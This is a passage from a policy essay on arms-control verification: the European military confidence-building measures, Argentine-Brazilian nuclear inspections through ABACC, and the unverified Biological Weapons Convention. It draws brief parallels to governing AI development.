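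Negotiations on stricter rules opened in Stockholm in January 1984. For eighteen months the delegates argued over whether to issue general promises not to use force, as the Soviets wanted, or to adopt concrete measures. Agreement became possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated it would accept inspections on its territory. The delegates stopped the conference clock on 19 September, their deadline, and adopted the document by consensus on the 22nd.

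| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size requiring notice | Over 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, with separate limits for heavy weapons |
| Observers | Optional | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops |
| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year |
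| Soviet or Russian territory covered | 250 km from the border | As far as the Urals | As far as the Urals |

The *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, reproduced by the U.S. Department of State (1986), gave a government 24 hours to answer an inspection request and required it to admit the inspectors within 36. The government could dispute the reasons for the inspection, but it went ahead anyway. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground or the air, although the host could keep them out of sensitive sites. The document also banned exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless the host had announced them two years ahead, so a government could not invent an exercise at short notice to explain why it had assembled a very large force.

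According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. Soviet generals disliked the idea, and Lars-Erik Lundin, in a policy brief on the measures, recalls strong resistance from the military in several countries.

Like the Final Act, the Stockholm Document was politically rather than legally binding and set no penalties, but states complied with it. A British minister told Parliament that in 1987, the document's first year, the Warsaw Pact held eight exercises large enough to require observers and NATO held nine (Hansard, 1988). Another minister reported that the Warsaw Pact's exercises had complied (Hansard, 1989), and Britain, as a NATO member, had no reason to flatter Moscow. By 1990, on-site inspections had become "a routine and regular part" of the arrangement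 (Hansard, 1990).

### The Vienna Documents and Open Skies

The first Vienna Document, adopted in 1990, added a yearly exchange of data on forces, weapons and military budgets, with visits to check it. It also let any state demand an explanation of another's unusual military activity. Later versions lowered the thresholds and brought in the new states of the former Soviet Union. According to Wikipedia's article *Vienna Document*, there were on average about 90 inspections and 45 visits to check data each year between 1992 and 2012.

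The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, unlike the Vienna Documents, was legally binding. It revived Eisenhower's idea by allowing each party to fly unarmed observation aircraft over the whole territory of any other. Each state had to accept as many flights as it was entitled to make. Russia and Belarus, which counted as a single party, accepted up to 42 a year. Flights began in August 2002, and the parties had made more than 1,500 by 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*.

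### Did the early measures lead to the later ones?

Notice was optional at first, then inspection became compulsory, and treaty flights followed. Each step seems to have built trust for the next. Lundin suggests that the measures helped prepare for conventional and even nuclear disarmament. An essay from the Hamburg institute IFSH (2002) also credits them with succeeding amid distrust and opening the way to larger steps, while the parallel talks on cutting troops in Central Europe failed.

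The timing better supports another explanation, a change of policy in Moscow. Ten years of the Helsinki measures produced mostly complaints, and the breakthrough at Stockholm came after Gorbachev took power. He was also accepting other foreign monitoring around that time. American seismologists had reached Kazakhstan two months before the Stockholm agreement, and inspections under the INF Treaty followed two years after it. The change of policy accounts for all three, whereas good experience with Helsinki notices can't, because there had been so little of it.

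But the early measures did help, because the Final Act provided for follow-up meetings, which continued through the worst years of the early 1980s. In February 1981, fourteen months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to extend the rules to the Urals. In 1983 a meeting in Madrid decided that the next measures must be binding, verifiable and militarily significant. When Gorbachev took power in 1985, a conference was already considering a detailed NATO proposal. NATO had asked for 45 days' notice and eventually got 42. Without Helsinki, the two sides would have had to start this work after 1985, and nobody can say how long it would have taken.

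Relations worsened from the late 1990s even though the measures were still in force and inspectors kept making their visits, which suggests that the measures did not improve relations by themselves. The OSCE, which grew out of the Helsinki conference, argued in a 2010 article that these rules had helped to keep outside powers from exploiting the wars in Yugoslavia. That is possible, but those powers were then on unusually good terms, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of good relations.

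### Staying under the threshold

Any rule that applies only above a certain number of troops gives states a reason to report fewer. Before its Kavkaz-2008 exercise, Russia announced 8,000 troops, just below the 9,000 that would have required notice. Official Russian sources later put the number at 15,000, according to RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017). The exercise left troops in position for the war with Georgia that August.

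A state can also split an exercise to keep each part below the size that requires notice. The Stockholm rules counted troops together only if they took part in one activity under a single operational command, and the host was best placed to say where one activity ended and the next began. A rule requiring notice of AI training runs above a certain size would give developers the same incentive to split them.

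The dispute over Zapad-2017 showed how hard it is to prove that a state has understated the size of an exercise to avoid observation. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for the joint exercise, 300 below the threshold for compulsory observers. Before it began, senior NATO figures spoke of 100,000. Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets With Zapad-2017*, found no visible evidence for that number and cited later estimates of 45,000 and 48,000. He calls Russian misreporting an established way of avoiding the rules, but warns that counting NATO's simultaneous exercises the same way would combine unrelated ones. The Arms Control Association reported that Western governments eventually conceded that the true number was probably closer to the official one. Belarus was not obliged to invite observers to its part of the exercise, but it invited them from many countries.

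Snap drills avoided advance notice through an exception that had been in the rules since 1986. Commanders sometimes test readiness by ordering troops out without warning, and 42 days' public notice would spoil the test. The Stockholm Document therefore let a state report such a drill when it began, and required observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Russia reportedly held 43 snap drills between 2013 and 2017, or about nine a year, some with as many as 100,000 troops, according to The Strategist's *Zapad 2017*. In the example at the start of this section, nine unannounced exercises a year instead of one would cut the chance that an unannounced gathering is an attack from one in 100 to about one in 900. Each drill may have been allowed, but Russia's neighbours came to expect sudden troop movements because there were so many.

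Some of the decay involved no bad faith. Armies had shrunk, so by 2010 ordinary exercises rarely reached thresholds designed for the Cold War. According to the OSCE's article, even the deployments before the 2008 war had not required observers, and states tended to use up the three inspections their rivals had to accept each year within the first few months, so no state could demand another until the next year. Proposals to lower the thresholds and raise the quota needed consensus, and the participating states have not reissued the document since 2011, although they are supposed to do so every five years.

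### The end of Open Skies for Russia and the United States

Open Skies broke down over partial restrictions on flights. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also kept aircraft at least 10 kilometres from its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, which it treated as independent states outside the treaty. Georgia responded by refusing Russian flights, and in 2018 the dispute stopped all Open Skies flights for a year (The Wilson Quarterly, 2021). Russia had its own complaints, including American restrictions over Alaska and Hawaii.

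The United States withdrew from the Treaty on Open Skies in November 2020, citing Russian violations. Russia then demanded written guarantees that the remaining members would not share their data with the United States and would allow flights over American bases in Europe. Sixteen European states rejected Russia's deadline but offered to keep talking, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. President Biden had criticized the American withdrawal as a candidate, but in 2021 his administration decided not to rejoin, saying that doing so while Russia was still in violation would send the "wrong message". Russia left the treaty that December.

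Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and Canada had made more than half of its flights there. The 32 remaining members could still fly over one another, but NATO countries had no interest in doing so. The United States withdrew to punish Russia for obstructing some flights, and its allies eventually lost all their flights over Russia as a result.

### Ukraine's request in February 2022

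On 11 February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering on Ukraine's borders. Russia had 48 hours to reply. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia did not reply, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*. A Russian spokeswoman insisted that Moscow had replied that nothing unusual was happening, so there was nothing to explain, according to Interfax's *Russia refused to attend OSCE Ukraine meeting*. Germany and France later complained that Russia had neither replied "properly" nor supplied any information, which is consistent with both accounts.

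Russia also stayed away from the consultations that followed, which 44 states attended, and from a meeting of all participating states on 18 February. The record of that meeting, the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022), contains Ukraine's estimate that between 126,500 and 150,000 Russian troops were near its border or in Crimea. The lower figure is fourteen times the number of troops that requires notice.

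Belarus did attend the meetings about Union Resolve, its joint exercise with Russia, and invited Lithuania and Latvia to watch the last three days, but it would not say how many troops were there. It claimed the number was below the threshold, although one of its own generals had said that almost the entire Belarusian army would take part. Lithuania replied, in the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022), that voluntary openness could not replace the agreed measures. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, partly from Belarus.

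The measures failed to prevent this war, but they were meant to stop governments from going to war through misunderstanding or miscalculation, and Russia attacked deliberately. A government that has decided to invade loses little by missing a meeting in Vienna. The invasion is therefore weak evidence about whether notice and observation can prevent an accidental war. The lack of an accidental war between the blocs after 1975 is also weak evidence, since there had been none before 1975 either.

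The claim that Russia's refusal gave warning is stronger. If Russia had really been holding an exercise, it could easily have calmed its neighbours by giving troop numbers and a date for their return. On 18 February, Canada's delegation asked what Russia had to hide. Satellites had already shown where the troops were, so the refusal mattered mainly as evidence of what Moscow intended to do with them.

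Russia's refusal to explain its build-up was an unreliable warning of invasion, though. Russia had given almost the same answer during an earlier build-up in April 2021, and no invasion followed for ten months. A government that wanted only to frighten Ukraine might also have refused to explain itself. Six days before the invasion, Ukraine's own delegation told the meeting that it was still convinced diplomacy would prevail. The Vienna Document also did not set out what anyone should do after a refusal. The European Union, acting outside the Vienna rules, threatened severe sanctions if Russia attacked, but not for its refusal to explain the build-up.

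Shortly before the war, Russia stopped accepting inspections, citing COVID-19, and in 2023 it refused to supply its yearly military data. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reported that fifty other countries had sent theirs by that February. In March, Russia's chief delegate in Vienna complained that his government had learned of Orion-23, a large exercise in France, from the press instead of through the Vienna Document's official channels, the Arms Control Association reported.

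## Argentina and Brazil: nuclear rivals who inspect each other

In the late 1970s, Argentina and Brazil were military dictatorships with contingency plans for war against each other, and both were starting secret work on enriching uranium. They now inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The inspections continued through the COVID-19 pandemic, which Russia gave as its reason for turning inspectors away. ABACC completed every inspection in its yearly plan, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

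### Two secret programmes

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also make bomb material by enriching it further. Most countries therefore accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that no nuclear material goes into weapons. Argentina and Brazil kept their most sensitive plants outside safeguards. They also refused to join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and bars every other member from having them.

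Argentina built a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Its officials said they needed the plant because the Carter administration had cut off enriched uranium for a reactor Argentina was building in Peru. In 1979 Brazil's armed forces began a "parallel" programme, with separate laboratories for the army, navy and air force. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, report that the programme's main funding came from trading uranium concentrate to Iraq for oil. Their book records a three-day meeting in 2012 at which former officials from both countries went through declassified documents with historians.

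The two governments had quarrelled since 1967 over Itaipu, a dam that Brazil and Paraguay planned on the Paraná River just upstream of Argentina. Both were also developing missiles. *The Long View* (Americas Quarterly, 2015) quotes an American intelligence estimate from September 1982 that a nuclear device would upset "security relationships" across the region. Some Brazilian officers openly wanted one. When a Brazilian general spoke in favour of nuclear weapons in September 1985, Argentina's ambassador asked the foreign minister to explain. A month later Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice left its route to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

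### From the dam to a joint agency

The generals settled the dam dispute in 1979. In May 1980 General João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935, and while there he signed the two countries' first nuclear cooperation agreement. The countries had tried and failed to draft one four times since 1967. The agreement did not give either country access to the other's secret programme.

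In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium. It had first told Brazil's president, Figueiredo, in a private letter, and he replied with congratulations. The letter leaked to the newspaper Folha de São Paulo, which reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a bomb. Such a letter is easy to send, and Brazil had a better reason to stay calm, since one of its diplomats in Buenos Aires had worked out that the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu did not have enough electricity to run its compressors on a large scale. Even so, Brazil stepped up its own enrichment work.

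Raúl Alfonsín became Argentina's president that December, and in 1985 his government proposed that the two countries inspect each other's nuclear plants. Brazil replied that the matter was sensitive. It had immediately rejected the same idea in 1977, when Paul Findley, an American congressman, took it to both capitals. In November 1985 Alfonsín met José Sarney, Brazil's first civilian president in two decades, at Foz do Iguaçu, and they declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful. Argentina wanted the declaration to mention "bilateral safeguards", but Brazil would agree only to a joint working group. Alfonsín also offered to go straight to the Itaipu dam with Sarney, to show that he considered the old quarrel finished.

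In August 1986 Folha de São Paulo revealed that Brazil's air force had drilled deep shafts at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, apparently for nuclear tests. Brazil told Argentina the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. "We did not ask for more," recalled Adolfo Saracho, who handled nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, calls Cachimbo a nuclear test facility and writes that Brazil kept denying this until 1990.

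Alfonsín showed Sarney around Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. Two months later, Sarney sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could enrich uranium too, before announcing it publicly. Alfonsín toured Brazil's enrichment site at Aramar in April 1988. That November, Sarney visited Argentina's plant at Ezeiza for extracting plutonium, the other main bomb material, from used fuel.

The presidents' visits couldn't show whether any uranium was missing, but they were hard to undo, because a government can't make a plant secret again after showing it to its rival. They also let each president show his own armed forces that he was in charge of nuclear policy. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, had advised Sarney against exchanging visits because he expected, correctly, that pressure for more openness would follow. In November 1990 the next two presidents, Carlos Menem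 of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil, agreed on a common system of nuclear accounts and inspections, and in July 1991 they created ABACC to run it.

### How the inspections work

Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, and vice versa. The inspectors work in the nuclear industry at home, and ABACC calls on them for particular missions. ABACC believes this makes them more effective, presumably because people who run such plants know where material could go missing. Each country appoints two of the governing commission's four members and supplies six of the secretariat's twelve officials. The two top officials, one from each country, swap posts every year.

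An inspection is much like a financial audit. Plants keep accounts of their nuclear material, and the two countries report these accounts to ABACC. Inspectors then measure and sample the material to check it against the accounts. On separate visits, they check that the plant still matches its declared design. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

| ABACC in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
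| --- | --- | --- |
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Enrichment facilities | 2 | 3 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Unannounced inspections, included above | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check plant design | 39 | 22 |
| Days of inspectors' work | 156 | 387 |

Brazil took up more of the inspectors' time partly because its Angra 2 power station was moving used fuel into dry storage, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously from April to September. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections. It had 75 facilities under safeguards and 98 inspectors available.

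ABACC found no evidence in 2024 that either country had broken the agreement. Outsiders might doubt this finding, since two neighbours who both want a clean report could overlook each other's violations. In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, in force since March 1994, under which the IAEA also inspects the plants. The two agencies share cameras and instruments and carry out joint inspections, but the IAEA reaches its own conclusions. ABACC can only report what it finds, whereas the IAEA's board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

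### Why they agreed

Cooperation began under military governments, which settled the dam dispute, signed the 1980 agreement and sent the first advance notice. The return to civilian rule therefore can't explain how cooperation began, but it helps explain why it deepened and why Argentina was always the one pushing for it. The Argentine military had lost the Falklands War and was in no position to resist Alfonsín. Brazil's generals had handed over power undefeated, so Sarney had to move more slowly.

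Both countries also resented outside pressure. A 1978 American law blocked nuclear exports to states that refused full safeguards, and the Carter administration persuaded West Germany not to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Spektor argues that Brazil accepted nuclear ties with Argentina to help it resist demands to join the NPT. In January 1984 an American diplomat told an Argentine colleague that relations would "improve substantially" if the two countries renounced nuclear explosives and adopted mutual inspections. So even a government that did not fear its neighbour had reason to want an inspection agreement. This explains why the two countries set up their own agency before joining the NPT, which Argentina did in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. But both were under the same pressure throughout the 1980s, and for most of that time only Argentina wanted inspections.

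Ricupero said Brazil was reluctant because it was behind Argentina. Before 1987, he recalled, it was very difficult to persuade the Brazilian nuclear establishment to move forward. Once Brazil could also enrich uranium, "it was as if we had tied the game", and both sides could more easily accept a freeze. Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race includes a similar case, where the leader is willing to pause but the country behind it is not.

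Friendships among scientists probably helped at the start. The heads of the two nuclear commissions knew each other from the IAEA's board, and many researchers had trained together in Europe and the United States. But these contacts had not prepared Brazil's government for the news about Pilcaniyeu, which Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, then at Brazil's National Security Council, remembered as a surprise.

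Low military stakes best explain the cooperation. Neither country could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and Argentina had more pressing enemies, having nearly fought Chile in 1978 and then fought Britain in 1982. By 1984 its military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely opponent in a regional war. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that the two countries' political rivalry had never become a nuclear one. In terms of the game described earlier, neither side stood to lose much by holding back while the other raced, so neither had to trust the other much.

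Other scholars think the danger was real. Spektor quotes João Resende-Santos, who wrote that strategists on both sides had concluded by 1976 that the two rivals were "nuclear-capable". Some of the evidence for low stakes comes from retired officials, and Mallea and colleagues warn that these officials tended to make the story sound smoother than it was. At a 1996 meeting of experts and policymakers, nobody challenged the view that the Cachimbo shafts had caused serious concern. But at the 2012 meeting Roberto Ornstein, a former official of Argentina's nuclear commission, said they had not provoked "any major concern". Argentina's behaviour at the time fits Ornstein's version better. Its government accepted the story about nuclear waste and invited Sarney to its own secret plant a year later, which it is unlikely to have done if it had feared a Brazilian bomb.

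### What a pair of AI rivals would have

The United States and China have few of these advantages. They have no stronger power to resent together, and neither is leaving a military dictatorship behind. Many of their AI researchers have studied or worked together, but Pilcaniyeu shows that scientists can be on good terms while their governments hide a major project. The largest difference is that Washington and Beijing both see AI as central to their military and economic power, whereas Argentina and Brazil were running short of money for programmes that neither urgently needed. Washington would therefore be unlikely to accept a one-page explanation if American intelligence found a secret Chinese data centre.

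Rival AI companies in the same country are a closer match, because they share an outside pressure, the threat of regulation. They could benefit from inspecting each other if it persuaded the government to hold off on stricter rules. The government would then worry about collusion, as outsiders did with ABACC, and would have the same reason to send its own inspectors.

### Hidden centrifuges at Resende

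From 2004, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at Brazil's industrial enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, saying that the inspectors might steal the design. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. Spektor describes hard negotiations with the IAEA, which remained critical of the policy.

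Inspectors can check a good deal without seeing the machines, because the uranium that goes in has to come out. Suppose they weigh 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium entering a plant, of which 0.711% is uranium-235. The plant turns it into fuel with 4% uranium-235 and waste with 0.3%. If P is the amount of fuel in kilograms, then

0.711 × 1,000 = 4P + 0.3(1,000 − P),

which gives about 111 kilograms of fuel and 889 of waste. If inspectors find all the waste but only 100 kilograms of fuel, 11 kilograms are missing.

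This calculation would not catch operators who secretly brought in extra uranium or enriched some uranium much further between visits. The number of centrifuges and the way pipes connect them would give inspectors clues to both. If inspectors cannot see these, they depend more on surprise visits and on samples of stray particles, which can show that someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. ABACC took 56 such environmental samples in the two countries in 2024. It has also trained its inspectors together with the IAEA's in procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende.

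When Spektor wrote in 2015, both countries were also refusing to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access. Some Argentines wanted to sign it. Others feared that it would make ABACC redundant and end Argentina's only means of monitoring the Brazilian programme, which they still felt a need to watch after more than twenty years of inspections. They had some reason to, since Lula's vice president, José Alencar, had publicly praised the value of a nuclear deterrent. According to a 2009 American embassy cable that Spektor cites, Argentine officials had considered what to do if Brazil left ABACC or moved toward a bomb. They would not build a bomb themselves, but would demonstrate their nuclear capability with something like a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

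### The submarine

In the parallel programme, Brazil's navy argued against nuclear weapons and wanted submarine reactors instead. The navy prevailed, but its first nuclear-powered submarine, the Álvaro Alberto, is still unfinished. The naval nuclear programme was Brazil's largest military investment in 2025, with 4.5 times the previous year's funding, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Programa nuclear da Marinha lidera investimentos e supera Gripen em 2025* (2026). In August 2026 President Lula visited Aramar to see the reactor being assembled and promised more money, according to Correia's *Lula promete recursos para submarino nuclear e alerta para fuga de cérebros* (2026). A month later, Petrov's *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (2026) put delivery at 2038, thirteen years late, and reported that the navy needed another $194 million a year.

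The submarine will be harder to inspect than Resende. Its fuel will spend long periods at sea, inside a reactor whose design the navy wants to keep secret, and inspectors can't visit a submarine on patrol. They could measure the fuel before it goes into the reactor and after it comes out, but in between they would have to take the navy's word that it was still on board.

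## The Biological Weapons Convention: agreement without verification

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, 189 states take each other's word that they have no biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors, and its permanent staff is a support unit of four people. By comparison, the body that implements the ban on chemical weapons carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

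### What the convention bans

The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. The ban depends on purpose, so a state may keep any germ or toxin in amounts it can justify for peaceful or protective work. A laboratory can grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, though most of the steps are the same.

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Talks on chemical and biological weapons were then stuck, largely because the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, which made a quick treaty possible. Washington no longer wanted the weapons and thought it would lose little if another country cheated, so in terms of the game described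 earlier, it needed little trust to sign.

Inspection would also have been hard. The inspectors in Argentina and Brazil can weigh the uranium going into a plant and coming out, but bacteria multiply. A state could destroy all but a single vial of its stock before a visit and regrow the rest afterward.

A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto the Council's decisions, so any of them could block an investigation of itself or an ally. The UN secretary-general can investigate alleged attacks without the Council's approval, but this power does not cover secret production.

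Only one party has ever complained to the UN Security Council, according to Wikipedia's article *Biological Weapons Convention*. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, a charge the article calls debunked. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and a resolution needs nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. No party ever complained about the Soviet Union, which ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

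### Biopreparat

In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for making drugs and vaccines. Its institutes did some drug and vaccine work, which gave them a reason to own fermenters and dangerous germs. They also developed plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases as weapons for the Ministry of Defence, which had its own laboratories.

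Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until 1992, estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak and that the whole programme employed about 60,000. He said that the military could stockpile hundreds of tonnes of anthrax and that a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make 300 tonnes in less than a year of wartime production. Alibek made a career in the United States from what he knew, and historians have doubted some of his details. But evidence from other defectors, Western visitors and Soviet documents also suggests that the programme employed tens of thousands.

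Alibek said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found that nobody had used them for years. The belief was convenient for people building weapons, and Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons regardless. But if the leaders shared that belief, inspections might have removed one of their reasons for cheating.

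### The anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Alibek later said the spores escaped because workers had failed to replace an exhaust filter. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The KGB took away hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples, which later showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

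The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference. Moscow repeated the story about the meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented it to audiences in the United States, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had studied the case for years, found it plausible. People do catch anthrax from meat, and the region had a history of the disease in animals.

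Meselson's team reached the city in 1992. The researchers interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind that day. Meselson concluded that the laboratory was the source. He could have used this simple method in 1979 if the Soviet government had let him in.

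### The admission and the trilateral visits

Western governments learned how large the programme was in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev privately in 1990. They had an insider's evidence and did not need the Council's permission to accuse Moscow publicly, but they kept the matter quiet because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while they were negotiating over Germany and nuclear arms.

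The Soviet biological weapons programme continued under Gorbachev during the same years in which he accepted American inspectors at a missile plant. His genuine openness about missiles was not evidence that the Soviet Union was complying with the ban on biological weapons.

In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and told a newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's biological sites, beginning with civilian ones. British and American teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited British and American sites, including a Pfizer drug plant.

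The three governments could not agree on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the visits stopped. Russia insisted on equal access abroad, while American drug companies disliked having Russian officials in their plants. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to the other two. The American government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Yeltsin could not or would not make his generals prove that they had stopped, even though an admission from a friendly president had seemed to settle the matter.

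### The annual declarations

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure. The forms are due by 15 April and now cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, publication policy, national laws, past weapons work and vaccine plants. For decades most parties did not submit them, as *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) and *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) show.

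| Year | Returns | Parties | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each year to 2020 | – | – | No more than half |
| 2023 | 106 | 185 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60% |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 | 189 | 57% |

The 2025 figure comes from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background document on the convention (2025). The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, partly because the unit had trained officials from 145 states.

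Most returns are open only to other governments. Shearer and colleagues count 104 returns for 2023 after removing duplicates, of which 31 were public. In August 2025 the public share was 35%. Governments can read the rest but seldom do. In the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), Daniel Feakes, head of the support unit, described a survey of about 60 national officials responsible for the convention. Only 7% regularly looked at other countries' returns, and 59% rarely or never did.

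Shearer and colleagues, who interviewed 53 diplomats and other experts, conclude that the declarations have not meaningfully increased confidence that parties comply. Low participation is only part of the reason. A government hiding a weapons programme can fill in the forms as easily as an honest one, so a completed form doesn't help tell them apart. The Soviet Union filed declarations from the first year, 1987, but left out its weapons programme.

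Filling in the returns also has a modest benefit at home, because a government has to find out what its own laboratories are doing, and its health, farming and defence ministries have to talk to each other. CBW Events, a reporting service run by the independent expert Richard Guthrie, lists this among the returns' benefits. AI companies or governments that had to file similar returns might learn as much about their own work as about their rivals' work.

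### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have created an international organization with inspectors. States would have declared their most relevant sites, and inspectors would have routinely visited some of them and investigated suspicious ones. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no rewording would make it acceptable.

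The United States argued that the protocol would catch few cheats and would burden honest states. Inspectors would mostly visit declared sites, and a government making weapons would make them elsewhere. Even at a guilty laboratory, inspectors would probably find equipment that also had a legitimate use. The United States had the largest biotechnology industry and a large biological defence programme, so it would have received many of the visits and risked the most commercial and military secrets. American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken controls on exports to suspect countries.

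Supporters answered that the protocol would be useful even if it could not prove that a country was complying. Routine visits would force a country that cheated to keep its weapons work away from its best laboratories, and under the protocol investigators could have gone to Sverdlovsk within days. Critics also suspected that the United States was hiding something. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American defence projects. In one, a government team built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do it unnoticed. The United States had not declared these projects in its annual returns. But the Nevada plant also supported the American argument, because it showed how little a hidden producer would need.

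The protocol faced obstacles besides American opposition. By early 2001 the parties still disagreed widely about visits and export controls, according to Wikipedia's article *Biological Weapons Convention*. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to limit export controls, which they saw as a way of keeping technology from them. The American refusal ended the talks because the negotiators worked by consensus. Some delegates wanted to continue without the United States, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) points out that a different rule would have allowed them to.

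### The working group since 2022

The parties did not formally return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven topics, including verification, transparency and scientific change, and it also decides by consensus.

In December 2024 the group came close to recommending a special conference to create two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help poorer countries with peaceful uses of biology. Russia objected that the group had to finish all seven topics first. The Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference disagreed with this reading of the mandate, but Russia's objection alone was enough to block the recommendation. The next day the group's Brazilian chair angrily told delegates, "Without trust, there is no multilateralism," in a speech reprinted in CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure*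 (2024). Russia has also blocked the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meetings since 2022 in a dispute over observers, so those meetings do little more than scheduling.

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close they were to consensus, because any state can withdraw its agreement to a paragraph if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in recent sessions, but only the United States opposed letting outside donors such as the European Union pay into the assistance fund. Delegates also still disagreed about whether future verification measures might be legally binding.

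The Italian ambassador warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". The group's tenth session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days left to finish the report. Even if the group succeeds, the convention will not get inspectors, because the draft would send verification to another working group for further discussion.

The rules allow the parties to vote, but they never have, because most governments fear being in the minority next time. Voting would also have limited effect, because an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A majority could create an inspectorate for itself, but the states it most wanted to inspect could stay out. Consensus lets those states also block rules for everyone else, including harmless measures such as creating a scientific advisory body.

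### Has the ban worked anyway?

No government today admits to having biological weapons or defends their use. Guthrie argues that the convention is a large part of why these weapons did not spread as widely as many people feared. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar claim to the working group in December 2026.

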